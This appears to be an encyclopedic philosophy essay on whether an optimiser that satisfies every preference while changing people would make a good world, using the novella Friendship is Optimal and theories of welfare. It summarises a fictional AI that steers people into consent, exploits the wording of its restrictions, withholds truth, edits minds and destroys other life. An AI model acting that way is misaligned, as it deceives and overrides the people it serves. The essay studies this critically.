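# Would a World That Meets Every Human Preference, but Changes What Humans Are, Be Good?

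## The world in question: every preference met, bodies and minds changed

A well-known kind of thought experiment in ethics involves a machine, here called the optimiser, that is far more capable than any human and arranges the world to meet people's preferences as fully as possible. A preference here means a person's wanting one state of affairs rather than another. To meet these preferences, the optimiser also changes the people, giving them different bodies and surroundings and altering some of what they want. Some people consider the resulting world a utopia, others a horror, and a fair number both. Their dispute belongs mainly to welfare ethics, the study of what makes a life go well. It also raises questions in population ethics, which deals with outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of them, and in the theory of personal identity, which concerns what it takes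 for someone to remain the same person through change.

The clearest statement of the case is *Friendship is Optimal*, a fan fiction novella that a writer using the name Iceman published online in late 2012. It borrows its setting from the children's cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*, whose characters are talking ponies in a land called Equestria. In the story, a machine persuades nearly all of humanity to give up their bodies and live permanently as ponies in a virtual world. The silly premise is useful because few readers already want to be ponies, so they have to judge a paradise that someone else might have chosen. The plot and rules below follow the summary on TV Tropes, a volunteer-edited wiki about recurring devices in fiction.

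### The rules of the story

The toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, Equestria Online, from a studio run by Hanna, one of the world's leading experts on artificial intelligence. To run the game, she builds Celest-A.I., which takes the form of Princess Celestia, the ruler in the cartoon the game is based on. Its only drive is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Hanna has reason to hurry because an earlier machine of hers showed signs of wanting to take over the world before her studio shut it down, and other programmers are building machines of their own. One of them accidentally produces an AI that Celest-A.I. destroys just before it can release a synthetic plague that would have fixed every human face in something resembling a smile. The editors at TV Tropes find hints that Hanna mostly foresees what Celest-A.I. will do and accepts it as the best outcome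 available before something worse wins.

Celest-A.I. maximises the satisfaction of each person's values. "Values" suggests something more settled than a passing wish, but for most purposes it means the same as "preferences". The machine knows each resident's mind completely and aims for the highest satisfaction theoretically possible for that person. It may only offer worlds that contain friendship and ponies, even to someone who would prefer a world without them. Its target can be written as the world w, among those allowed, with the highest s(w, p), where p is the person's preferences and s measures how far the world satisfies them. The machine can raise this score by changing the world to fit the person's preferences or by changing the preferences to fit the world.

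Celest-A.I. also may not upload anyone, or later alter anyone's mind, without that person's spoken or written consent, and it may not coerce anyone. Only the exact wording of these restrictions binds it, though, so it can arrange people's circumstances until they agree. It seldom lies outright, because people would stop trusting it, but it leaves out a lot.

Uploading means copying or moving a mind from a brain to a computer. In the story, it is irreversible because the procedure destroys the body. Many of the first people to upload are terminally ill. Later ones include Rachel, a child running away from an abusive mother; David, a lonely young man with no luck in dating; and Lars, who has grown rich from the game and finds that his money buys less and less as everyone else leaves.

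The transfer itself changes the mind in some ways. New arrivals can move their pony bodies as if they had done so for years, they know the right social gestures, and they find other ponies attractive. Beyond this, the machine seems to keep alterations to a minimum. Equestria differs from the cartoon in places where this avoids altering somebody's mind. Its ponies are vegetarian, for instance, but people who enjoyed meat can eat plants that taste of it. David has to learn magic from nothing, almost certainly because he valued starting from nothing. Residents can agree to larger changes. Some become far more intelligent or gain better memories, residents can have their boredom removed, and one man who is miserable as a pony lets the machine edit his mind so that he enjoys it.

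Bodies improve in ways most people would welcome. Health is perfect, and "dying" means some pain and a trip to the hospital. Pregnancy lasts three months, is painless, and happens only to those who want it. The machine removes the more tedious biological functions but keeps eating and sex, because many people like them. Mental suffering is still possible, although the machine tries to reduce it. Residents who ask to die permanently may do so if the machine concludes that death would satisfy their values.

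Each former human lives in a "shard", a region of Equestria that the machine designs for one person or a few. Most of the neighbours, friends and lovers there are made-to-order persons, conscious beings whom the machine created with a character and preferences to suit someone else's life. They are content with their own lives. TV Tropes reports that, according to Iceman, the machine values them and humans equally. Old friends can still meet, within limits. For example, James, who knew David on Earth, runs a coffee shop that connects to David's shard only now and then.

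Meanwhile, society on Earth collapses because people who did necessary but unpleasant jobs have left them. After some decades only one human remains, and he dies still refusing. Celest-A.I. then begins converting the whole planet, including every animal and plant, into computing material. It goes on to the rest of the galaxy and to other galaxies, destroying the civilisations it finds there and sparing only one species that happens to meet its programmed definition of "human". Hanna had not thought to forbid any of this. Inside Equestria, hundreds of millions of years pass and very few residents tire of living.

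### A divided readership

In *MLP*, a long review of the cartoon and its following, Gwern Branwen recalls that the novella divided its readers evenly between those who saw a utopia and those who saw a particularly horrifying dystopia. Branwen gives no count, so the even split is one observer's impression of online arguments. Branwen also reports that readers typically said the story's world would be hell but is better than the world today. This reaction combines two compatible judgements, that Equestria falls short of what a good world should be and that it is still better than present life. A reader who holds both could be counted in either camp, depending on which one they were asked about.

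Other readers reached similar conclusions. A post named after the story, *Friendship is Optimal*, on a forum devoted to the science-fiction setting Eldraeverse, said that most of the story's humans survive as recognisable descendants of themselves and get what they value, which makes them absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who tinkers with godlike machines. It still asked for stricter rules of consent and for ethical limits. On the forum LessWrong, in a reply that appears among *All of iceman's Comments + Replies*, the user jbash said they could live with this optimiser and called it "a relatively good outcome as possibilities go", a judgement that depends heavily on how bad the other possibilities are.

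Iceman seems to have meant the novella at least partly as a warning. TV Tropes, a second-hand source that anyone can edit, reports that he wrote it partly to draw attention to AI safety, and its editors take the lesson to be that the designer of such a machine has to get everything right. A companion page adds that some people had to be told that the story was cosmic horror and not wish-fulfilment. Iceman's own later post, *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), concerns the technology more than the ethics. In it he says he is proud of the story, but he rejects the theory that ordinary training would produce a neural network with hidden goals different from the ones its makers trained it on. His intention and his change of mind about how machines work don't settle whether the world he described would be good, since an author can set out to describe a hell and end up describing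 a place that would be good to live in, or the reverse.

### Six features that come apart

The world of *Friendship is Optimal* is hard to judge partly because it combines several things that people might object to separately. At least six of them can be removed without removing the others.

| Feature | In the story | The same world without it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed form | People live as ponies | People keep a human shape, in the same virtual land |
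| Changed preferences | The machine edits what people like, at uploading and later | New ponies keep their old likes and dislikes, and adjust as best they can |
| Virtual surroundings | Equestria runs on a computer | The machine builds a physical Equestria and living pony bodies to go with it |
| Steered consent | The machine arranges events so that people agree | The machine describes the offer plainly, then leaves people to decide |
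| Made-to-order companions | The machine creates conscious friends and lovers to suit each resident | All the company consists of other former humans |
| Destroyed outsiders | The machine turns other life and other civilisations into computing material | The machine uses lifeless matter only and leaves inhabited places alone |

Six features that may each be present or absent give 64 versions of the world, so two readers who disagree about whether "it" is good may well have different versions in mind. Published complaints about the world also concern different features. The TV Tropes page explains why the ending is sad by listing the extinction of the human species, the destruction of planets, species and civilisations, the drift towards a universe that is the same everywhere, and the likelihood that nobody inside will ever find out or be able to stop it. Much of that list concerns what happens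 outside Equestria. A reader who objects only to the fate of the aliens should therefore have no objection to a version in which the machine stays on Earth. The Eldraeverse post evidently objects to the handling of consent rather than to the change of body, since it says that the benevolent superhuman mind in its own setting would gladly offer friendship and ponies to anyone whose best life included them.

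Older fiction covers some of the other combinations. In Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), a world government breeds and conditions its citizens to want the lives it has planned for them, and keeps them calm with a drug. It does this in the physical world and without asking anyone. In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a computer that must protect and obey human beings gains control over matter and then grants people nearly anything they ask for, including immortality. Iceman knew Williams's novel and jokes about it when Hanna daydreams that her machine will discover some law of physics and become omnipotent at once, then scolds herself for magical thinking.

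Although a world could have some of these features without the others, several of them help the optimiser raise its score. David's shard has about twenty mares for every stallion, and Lars's has close to a hundred. If former humans had to supply all the company, a population with equal numbers of men and women could give David's arrangement to only one man in twenty, even if the women liked it. The other nineteen would have to want something else or go without. Made-to-order companions remove the conflict. Changing what the nineteen want would also remove it, so taking away one feature may make the machine rely more on another. Destroying other worlds does much less for the people already in Equestria. The machine has plenty of resources to run the place adequately while its probes are still travelling, so a ban on harming outsiders would make little difference to residents, at least early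 on.

How much one feature matters can also depend on the others. Pushy salesmanship looks worse when the customer is agreeing to an irreversible transfer, after which the seller may help shape what he likes, than when he can walk out after a week. It therefore helps to test each feature both by removing it from the full story and by adding it alone to ordinary life. If someone would happily spend a holiday in a pony's body but still recoils from the story when the aliens are spared, neither the body nor the aliens alone can explain the whole reaction. Another feature, or some pairing of features, must contribute to it.

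### Three accounts of a good life

Whether the residents live well depends on what living well is. Philosophers use "welfare" to mean how well a life goes for the person who lives it, and since Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) they have commonly sorted theories of welfare into three families. The theories agree on most everyday cases. A loving marriage, for example, is usually pleasant, wanted, and on most people's list of things worth having. The optimiser's world is interesting because the theories disagree about it.

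Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and the absence of pain make a life go well. Pleasure includes every kind of enjoyable experience, from a hot bath to the proof of a theorem, and pain includes grief and dread as well as toothache. For a hedonist, how well David is doing in Equestria depends on how his days feel to him and how long they go on feeling that way. Whether his friends were made to order or his apartment exists only in a computer makes no difference in itself. Hedonists can therefore easily accept much of the story, though they have difficulty with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that supplies any experiences a person might choose. They might still object to some of what Celest-A.I. does, even for its own residents. Celest-A.I. lets David struggle with magic because he values the struggle. A machine designed on hedonist principles would allow this only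 if the struggle, or what followed from it, felt better than the alternatives.

According to desire-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. This theory comes closest to the target Hanna wrote into her machine, and its defenders like it because it doesn't impose one person's idea of a good time on another. If David wants to earn his magic and Lars wants to drink, each does better by getting his own way. Some philosophers count the preferences people actually have, while others count only those they would have if they knew the relevant facts. The difference matters a great deal when a machine is about to offer someone an irreversible change. Desire theorists also disagree about external preferences, which concern things beyond the person's own life. Suppose a woman agrees to upload but still hopes that there will always be human beings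 walking about on Earth. The optimiser frustrates that hope completely, while meeting nearly every preference she has about her own days. Some desire theorists would say that her life goes worse as a result. Others hold that only preferences about one's own life can affect one's welfare, and they would treat the loss of humanity as bad in some other way, if it is bad.

Objective-list theory is the view that some things are good for a person whether or not the person wants them. Most lists include knowledge, achievement and friendship, and often pleasure too. An objective-list theorist has to judge Equestria item by item. Residents can learn and master difficult skills, which counts in its favour. It is less clear how much they understand about their own situation, since the machine hides so much from them. It is also unclear whether a companion who was designed to like you is a friend in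 the sense that deserves a place on the list. The theorist can grant that Lars is delighted with an endless round of drink and sex, and that he is getting exactly what he wants, and still think his life is a poor one. Critics find this overbearing because they doubt that anyone is entitled to tell Lars, after a few million contented years, that he has missed out.

The word "satisfaction" tends to blur the line between the first two of these theories because it has two meanings. A preference is satisfied when the world is as the person prefers, while felt satisfaction is an experience of contentment. For example, a man might want his estranged sister to recover from an illness. If she recovers and he never hears of it, his preference is satisfied, but he feels nothing. If she dies and a well-meaning friend writes to say that she is better, he feels relieved, but his preference is unmet. The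 two kinds of satisfaction usually occur together, since people commonly find out whether they got what they wanted, and machines like Celest-A.I. could make them occur together or separately.

David runs into this distinction in the story. Equestria awards points called bits, and he notices that an intellectual breakthrough earned him four times as many as a particularly good sexual encounter. He wonders whether the breakthrough will really make him four times as happy. If bits measured preference satisfaction, it wouldn't have to, because he might care about understanding something far more than he enjoys it. But bits may not measure much at all. TV Tropes describes them as good only for bragging rights and for nudging people who like to see a number go up. The plague of smiles that Celest-A.I. averted would have provided neither kind of satisfaction, since people can be forced to grin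 without having a preference met or feeling any pleasure.

### Good for each, good overall, right to bring about

Even with a settled theory of welfare, "good" could mean more than one thing. An outcome can be good for each person in it, meaning that each of their lives goes well. It can also be good overall, which depends on everyone affected and possibly on things other than welfare, such as the survival of a species. Whether it is right to bring the outcome about also depends on what someone would have to do to achieve it.

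A made-up example shows how these judgements can differ. Suppose ten people have lives worth 4 units of welfare each, and the optimiser raises each of them to 9. The change is better for each of the ten by 5 units, or 50 in total. Suppose also that, to make room, the optimiser kills ten strangers whose lives would otherwise have contained 6 more units each, a total loss of 60. Anyone who judges outcomes by adding up welfare must then call the change worse overall, by 10 units, even though every survivor is delighted with it. If the optimiser kills only six strangers, the loss is 36, and by the same method the change is an improvement of 14 units. Many people would still say that the optimiser did wrong, because it killed six bystanders who had not consented.

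A machine that made its offer honestly and accepted refusals might act rightly and still produce a less happy world, because fewer people would accept. Some philosophers also think a change can make the world better overall without benefiting anyone who already exists, such as adding a billion contented ponies to a universe where nobody else notices them. When Celest-A.I. claims that even human moral standards would not condemn what it does, it confuses three questions: whether it acts rightly, whether the world is better overall, and whether people's lives are better for them. It also doesn't say whose standards it means. It can point to a very large number of residents who are glad to be there. Their gladness is evidence about how well their lives are going for them, and strong evidence if hedonism is true. It is much weaker evidence about how the whole world compares with what the machine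 destroyed, and hardly any evidence about whether anyone should build such a machine.

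## The view that the world is good because people get what they want

People who approve of Equestria argue that a life goes well when the person living it gets what they want. The residents want health, company, love and something interesting to do, and they get these things for as long as they like. Their lives are therefore good, and a world full of good lives is a good world, at least if one sets aside the aliens. Few readers deny that most residents get what they want, so the argument depends mainly on whether that is enough for a good life.

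### Preferences as the final standard

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi argued that a person's own preferences are the final standard of what is good or bad for that person, a principle he called preference autonomy. Other people can still correct someone about the facts. A doctor can tell a patient that sweets are ruining his health, and the patient may then stop wanting them. But if the patient understands everything the doctor does and still prefers the sweets, the doctor has no grounds under this principle for saying that health would be better for him.

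In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* (2006), the philosopher Chris Heathwood specifies more exactly when satisfying a preference makes a life better. He counts only preferences for things wanted for their own sake. Someone who switches on a CD player to hear the Pixies gains from hearing the Pixies, but nothing extra from the player being on. He also requires that the person still have the preference when it is satisfied. Suppose a man has always wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday, but a week beforehand his taste changes to easy listening. Rock and roll would satisfy decades of earlier preferences, but Heathwood thinks it would do the man no good because he no longer wants it.

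Heathwood's finished theory also makes welfare depend on whether a person believes she has what she wants, rather than whether she has it. She gains whenever she wants something for its own sake and believes at that moment that she has it, and she loses whenever she wants it and believes that she doesn't. Each gain or loss equals the strength of the preference, and their sum is the welfare in her life. On this theory, the man with the estranged sister is better off for the kind but false letter about her recovery, and a recovery he never hears of doesn't benefit him. Heathwood accepts both results. He thinks a deceived life may lack dignity or achievement, but he treats these as separate from welfare. For readers who disagree, he describes a variant in which a satisfaction is worth more if the belief behind it is true.

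Hedonists can agree that Equestria's residents live well, and Heathwood thinks this is no coincidence. In his view, being pleased that something is so is just wanting it for its own sake while believing it, which would make the best form of hedonism and the best form of desire-satisfaction theory the same theory. Hedonists who take pleasure to be a kind of feeling won't accept this. They see giving people what they want as only a fairly reliable way to make them feel good, and they disagree with desire theorists when someone prefers the less pleasant life. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, mentions Freud, who near the end of his life refused painkilling drugs because he would rather think in torment than be confused and euphoric. Celest-A.I. could presumably cure him and so avoid having to choose between his preferences and his comfort.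 If it couldn't, following his preferences would mean leaving him in pain, while aiming only to make him feel better would mean giving him the drugs.

### A score for the world

To get from single lives to a whole world, a defender of Equestria can add up. The preference-utilitarian score of a world w is

V(w) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × dᵢⱼ(w)

where aᵢⱼ is the strength of person i's preference j, and dᵢⱼ(w) is the degree to which the world satisfies it, from −1 for complete frustration to +1 for complete satisfaction. The inner sum covers one person's preferences and the outer sum covers everybody. According to Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, most or all desire theorists give stronger preferences more weight, but they disagree about whether it also matters how long someone has had them.

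Adding up preferences across people requires a common unit. Harsanyi proposed imagining oneself in another person's position, with that person's tastes, and comparing that with being in one's own position. A machine that reads minds completely would have far better information for this comparison than any economist, but it would still need a rule for deciding when two people's preferences are equally strong.

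Ruth is the woman who agrees to upload while still hoping that there will always be human beings on Earth. The example below leaves out that hope for now and uses invented numbers.

| Ruth's preference | Strength | On Earth | In Equestria | Same machine, no pony rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To understand difficult things | 10 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| To be healthy | 8 | −0.5 | +1 | +1 |
| To spend time with her friends | 8 | +0.5 | +1 | +1 |
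| To have a human body | 4 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| **Total score** | | **4** | **22** | **30** |

Ruth loses 8 points by giving up her human body and gains 26 from everything else, for a net gain of 18. If a million people have preferences like hers, the total rises by 18 million. A neighbour whose only preference is to go on farming, with a strength of 10, may drop from +10 to −10 when the town around him empties and he can no longer buy parts for his tractor. Anyone who judges the world by a plain sum has to accept that his loss of 20 hardly changes the total.

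### Who may call a contented resident badly off?

Suppose a visitor tells Ruth, after her first happy century, that she is badly off because she no longer has hands. Ruth remembers what she gave up, and she wouldn't go back. It is hard to see what the visitor could know about her welfare that she doesn't. Heathwood uses this kind of argument against hedonists. If someone's life is full of friendship, truth and solitude, and these are exactly what she wants, he finds it "arrogant and paternalistic" to insist that she is doing badly because she doesn't get enough pleasure. A defender of Equestria can say the same to a critic who thinks that Ruth's life lacks hands, authenticity or contact with nature.

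Some evidence suggests that outsiders misjudge unfamiliar lives. Nick Bostrom, in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), points out that many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live as paraplegics, while most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. He also cites a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98. About 41 per cent would not have given up any of their remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and the patients were willing to give up much less time than the people speaking on their behalf had assumed. If we are this bad at imagining old age, we are probably worse at imagining life as a pony. The comparison is weaker for residents whose minds the machine has edited, since nobody had changed the patients' tastes before asking them.

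The anti-paternalist argument, however, can be about whether others may interfere with a person's life or about whether that life is good for her. Someone can hold that nobody may drag Lars away from his endless party and still consider it a poor life, just as a mother can think that her grown son is wasting his life but has the right to. The defender needs preference autonomy to conclude that Lars is living well, and a general dislike of interference can't establish it. The philosopher Peter Railton gives a better reason for accepting the principle. He argues in *Facts and Values* (1986) that something can hardly be good for a person if she wouldn't care about it even when she was rational and understood it fully. This counts against the claim that Ruth's good consists of things she would never care about, but it doesn't show that everything she cares about is good for her.

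Anyone moved by anti-paternalism should also be uneasy about judging a life by adding up its satisfied preferences, because the total can favor a life other than the one the person would prefer. Parfit imagines choosing between fifty years of superb life, full of love and achievement, and an indefinitely long life that is always barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If every satisfied preference adds a little, the dull life wins once it is long enough, even though he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he led. He therefore finds it more plausible to count only "global" preferences, which concern one's life as a whole or a large part of it. *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025) argues that this view is equivalent to judging lives by how satisfied people are with them, and that it is the only theory on which you really decide for yourself what makes your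 life go well. The choice between adding up preferences and counting only global ones matters a great deal where people live for hundreds of millions of years. A machine that adds up daily satisfactions could justify almost any mediocre life by making it long enough, whereas one that follows global preferences would have to ask residents whether they want such a long, mediocre life.

### Preferences that already favour great change

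Bostrom collected his evidence to argue that changes much larger than hooves could be good for us. He calls a being posthuman if at least one of its general capacities goes far beyond what any present human could reach without new technology. He considers three capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking (including appreciating music or humour), and enjoying life and responding fittingly to events and other people. He claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that most people alive now could benefit from becoming posthuman.

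Bostrom starts from what people already want. They go to the doctor, put airbags in cars and ask for higher pay to do dangerous work. In one survey, only 27 per cent said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. Oddly, 64 per cent said later in the same survey that living that long would be worth it even if they had to watch their diet, exercise regularly and avoid smoking, alcohol and stress. Bostrom guesses that the second question felt more like a practical choice, while the first prompted people to sound as if they had come to terms with death.

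He sees a similar pattern in mental abilities. Musically gifted people seem at least as eager as anyone else to become more musical, though he bases this on anecdote and his own observation. If every improvement up to the present human limit is worth having, it would be a strange coincidence if that stopped being true exactly at the limit. He compares humanity to a tribe in a deep, narrow valley. When one member climbs the ridge and reports plains, forests and a sea, the others would be unwise to assume that everything valuable lies in the valley.

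This helps the defender of Equestria because it makes radical change a consequence of ordinary preferences. If a machine fully met Ruth's wish to be healthy and to understand difficult things, she would become posthuman in Bostrom's sense without having to adopt a new ideal, even if she kept her hands and face. It may therefore be impossible to satisfy human preferences without changing humans a lot, since many of those preferences are to be healthier, cleverer or calmer than humans are.

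Still, Bostrom's conclusion is narrower than a defence of Equestria would need. He sets aside risks, costs and effects on society. He assumes that posthumans would live among others like themselves in a society that suits them, and that they would not have acquired their capacities by "Faustian" means. Many readers would call a bargain with Celest-A.I. Faustian. He also concedes that people's wanting something doesn't prove that it is valuable, because they might stop wanting it if they knew more. And he allows for exceptions such as Mr Bloggs, who is so committed to Mrs Bloggs that he would never go against her most central preferences, one of which is that he not become posthuman. Better health and a sharper mind might then be bad for him, all things considered, unless her preference changes.

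### One body for everybody

Someone who judges worlds by preferences can approve of Equestria and still find fault with it. Without the rule about friendship and ponies, Celest-A.I. could choose from all the same worlds and many others, so the best available score could only stay the same or go up. It would stay the same only if dropping the ponies could make no one better off, not even people who never wanted to be ponies. For Ruth, the rule lowers the score from 30 to 22. The loss would be larger for someone who hated the idea of having an animal's body or who wanted to be left alone.

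Celest-A.I. can make up some of this loss by changing what people like, as it did for the man who was miserable as a pony. Whether such a change benefits him is disputed, but even if it does, the machine is fixing a problem caused by its own rule. A defender who takes preferences as the final standard ought to want a different machine, one that lets people choose their own form, including the one they already have. The proposal in the Eldraeverse post *Friendship is Optimal*, which would offer ponies only to those whose best life includes them, follows the preference standard more closely than Hanna's program does. Some people in such a world would hardly change, and others would become unrecognisable. The argument from preferences supports that kind of variety much better than it supports Equestria.

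### Hopes for the rest of humanity

Ruth's score still leaves out her external preference, the hope that there will always be human beings on Earth. If this preference has strength x, her total becomes 4 + x on Earth and 22 − x in Equestria, and the two are equal when x is 9. So if Ruth cares only a little more about humanity's future than about her own health, Equestria may make her life worse by the same measure that seemed to favour it. Many people have strong hopes for a nation, a faith or the species, and some would give up a lot of comfort for them.

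The defender may reply that this hope isn't about Ruth's own life and shouldn't count. Parfit's best-known example supports this. He meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, strongly wants the stranger to recover, and never sees him again. The stranger does recover, and Parfit never finds out. If every satisfied preference makes a life better, the recovery was good for Parfit, and he finds this impossible to believe. (Philosophers usually call this the case of the stranger on the train. As Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, explains, the train comes from an earlier passage in Parfit's book.)

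Parfit suggests counting only preferences about one's own life, but that still includes some things the person never learns about. In one of his examples, an exiled father wants his children's lives to go well but never learns what happens to them. If an avalanche kills one of them, his own life is no worse. If their lives go badly because of how he raised them, his life is worse, since he wanted to be a successful parent and failed. By this reasoning, Ruth's hope for humanity wouldn't count. But a conservationist who had spent forty years trying to save a wetland would have a worse life once Celest-A.I. turned it into computing material, even if she never found out.

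Mark Carl Overvold proposed a stricter test in 1980. He counted a person's preference only if that person has to exist at any time when what they want is the case. Ruth's hope fails this test because there could be humans on Earth long after she was gone, and the conservationist's wish that the wetland survive fails for the same reason.

Heathwood thinks both restrictions exclude too much. A fan's wish for her team to win can be as strong and as central to who she is as most of her wishes about herself, and a victory seems to be a good thing in her life. Ruth's hope for humanity looks more like the fan's loyalty than like a moment's sympathy for a stranger. Heathwood would count that hope, but its effect on Ruth's welfare would depend on what she believes. She is worse off if she knows that the last human has died, but not if Celest-A.I. lets her think there are still people on Earth. A machine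 that maximised this kind of score would therefore have a good reason not to tell her.

Ronald Dworkin's objection to external preferences, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), had more to do with fairness. He argued that when governments add up preferences to decide what to do, including preferences about what other people should have counts some people's interests twice and makes how well someone fares depend on what others think of him. Suppose Tom would gain 20 points by becoming a pony, while nine neighbours each have a preference, of strength 2, that he shouldn't. Granting his wish takes each neighbour from +2 to −2, a total loss of 36. A machine that counted every preference would refuse Tom, although none of the neighbours cares much and only Tom would become a pony. A machine that ignored external preferences would grant his wish.

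Excluding these preferences therefore makes Equestria look much better, and it protects people like Tom. But it is hard to reconcile with anti-paternalism. Ruth may sincerely say that the survival of humanity matters more to her than her health, and the defender would be telling her that this preference doesn't count. No machine could meet every external preference anyway, since some people hope humanity will stay as it is and others hope it won't. A defender can follow Dworkin and leave external preferences out of what the machine adds up, but should then stop claiming that everyone in Equestria gets what they want.

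### Actual, informed and idealised preferences

So far, Ruth's preferences have been her actual ones, including any mistakes. Harsanyi wanted to correct for mistakes. The economist Ng quotes his 1997 definition of informed preferences as those a person would have if he had all the relevant information and had made full use of it. Someone who uploads because he is lonely, without knowing what the machine plans to do with the planet, acts on an actual preference. His informed preference might be not to upload, or he might still prefer to.

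Heathwood doesn't think the correction is necessary. Suppose a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Heathwood says that quenching his thirst is good for him in itself, but that drinking is bad for him all things considered, because the illness frustrates many more of his preferences later. This lets Heathwood criticise a preference for its consequences without appealing to what a wiser man would have wanted. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood extends this defence to irrational, pointless and artificially aroused preferences. It would presumably cover a longing for Equestria that Celest-A.I. itself had aroused. On this view, if the longing leads to a very long life of satisfied preferences, giving in to it was good for the person, however it arose.

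Railton thinks the better-informed self should act as an adviser. In his essay *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants milk, but doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie depends on what a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want in his present condition. In this case, the informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Asking what the informed Lonnie would want for himself could give the wrong answer, since someone who knows everything has different needs from someone who doesn't. Heathwood objects that the informed Lonnie might not care what happens to the ordinary one.

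Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed an idealised standard for a machine to follow in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agree and refrain from acting where they diverge. Such a machine would be unlikely to turn everyone into ponies. It would also take Ruth's hope for humanity into account if she still held that hope after the extrapolation and enough other people came to share it.

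David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that anyone could be informed enough to compare all the lives open to her. She would need to know what each is like from the inside, and some lives depend on ignorance. Someone who knows everything the modern world offers can't experience life in a closed religious community as its members do. If she tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones, and if she forgets each before the next, it is unclear how she could compare them. Sobel adds that a perfectly informed self might see an ordinary human life as we see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead.

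Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that someone able to take in all these points of view would have to be very different from the person whose good is being judged. If so, it is unclear why Ruth should accept this stranger's preferences as the standard for her own life. The objection is especially awkward here because Ruth wants to know whether becoming a very different being would be good for her, and the idealised standard relies on the preferences of someone who is already very different from her.

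People may also keep odd preferences even when fully informed. Parfit recalls John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass. The man may know that he could do important mathematics instead and still prefer the grass. According to Parfit, the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick dealt with such cases by requiring that a person's desires be "in harmony with reason", which assumes that there is good reason to want some things and not others. Heathwood suspects that many people who appeal to idealised preferences partly hold an objective-list theory but don't like to admit it because it sounds paternalistic. A defender of Equestria who adopts Sidgwick's requirement can say that some residents chose badly, but can no longer object in principle when a critic tells a contented resident that she is badly off.

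## The view that a good life needs more than met preferences

Anyone who accepts, as Sidgwick did, that there is good reason to want some things and not others may then ask which things those are and whether the residents of Equestria have them. Some critics think the residents would lead impoverished lives even if every one of them were content. Lars, who asks for nothing beyond his endless party, is the easiest example. Since he has no complaint, these critics need an account of what is worth having that doesn't depend on what he wants.

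### A list of things worth having

Parfit's appendix gives examples of what an objective-list theory might include. The good things are moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. The bad things include being betrayed, manipulated, slandered or deceived, losing one's liberty or dignity, and taking pleasure in cruelty. Equestria does well on some of these and badly on others.

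| Item | What residents have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developing one's abilities | David learns magic from nothing, and some residents become far more intelligent | Work that anyone's survival depends on |
| Knowledge | Almost unlimited time to study | The truth about what the machine does outside Equestria |
| Moral goodness | Chances to be kind to friends and neighbours | People in desperate need of help |
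| Having children | Painless pregnancy for those who want it | Much real responsibility, if the machine prevents every serious mistake |
| Freedom from manipulation | A machine that seldom lies outright | A machine that doesn't arrange events behind their backs |

The items on the list have no weights, so the list doesn't determine how good Equestria is overall. A theorist who cares most about knowledge and ability could rate Ruth's life above any human life so far, while one who thinks manipulation ruins the value of everything it affects could rate it below an ordinary life on Earth.

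A desire theorist can put most of these items on a list too, because most people want them. Parfit explains that the two theories still differ about why the items matter. A desire theorist thinks deception is bad for people because they don't want it, whereas a list theorist thinks they don't want it because it is bad for them. The theories can therefore disagree about someone who doesn't mind being deceived, or who wants something terrible. Parfit imagines a man who knows all the alternatives and most wants to cause other people as much pain as he can without being detected. A theory based only on the man's preferences about his own life implies that this would be the best life for him. A list theorist can say that it would be a wretched one.

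### Wanting what is worth wanting

Hedonists reasonably ask defenders of objective list theories whether knowledge or the awareness of beauty would be good for a person who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue. Many people answer no, and hedonists conclude that only the enjoyment was valuable. Parfit thinks this is too quick, because it assumes that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. He suggests that what is good for someone might be a combination, such as having knowledge or loving someone while strongly wanting to, and that either part alone might have little or no value.

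A simple version of this combined view multiplies how worthwhile an activity is, from 0 to 1, by how much the person wants it, from 0 to 10. With invented numbers, Ruth's study of difficult things might score 0.9 × 10 = 9. Lars's party, which he wants just as much, might score 0.1 × 10 = 1. A scholar who hates every page he reads would score 0.9 × 0 = 0. A machine that counted only wanting would rate Ruth and Lars equally, while one that counted only worth would keep the scholar reading. The combined view avoids some of the paternalism of a plain list of goods, since nobody benefits from good things they don't want, but it still implies that Lars could be much better off than he is.

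The desire theorist has a strong reply, which is that people do want knowledge and achievement, often more than comfort, so a competent optimiser will supply them. Both will have to be real, since merely feeling that he had learned magic would not meet David's preference. For people like David and Ruth, the two theories therefore recommend nearly the same world. The reply doesn't help with Lars, who wants neither knowledge nor achievement. Critics can also still worry about what David and Ruth will want after a million years in a place where they can ask the machine to change their tastes.

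### Human abilities at their best

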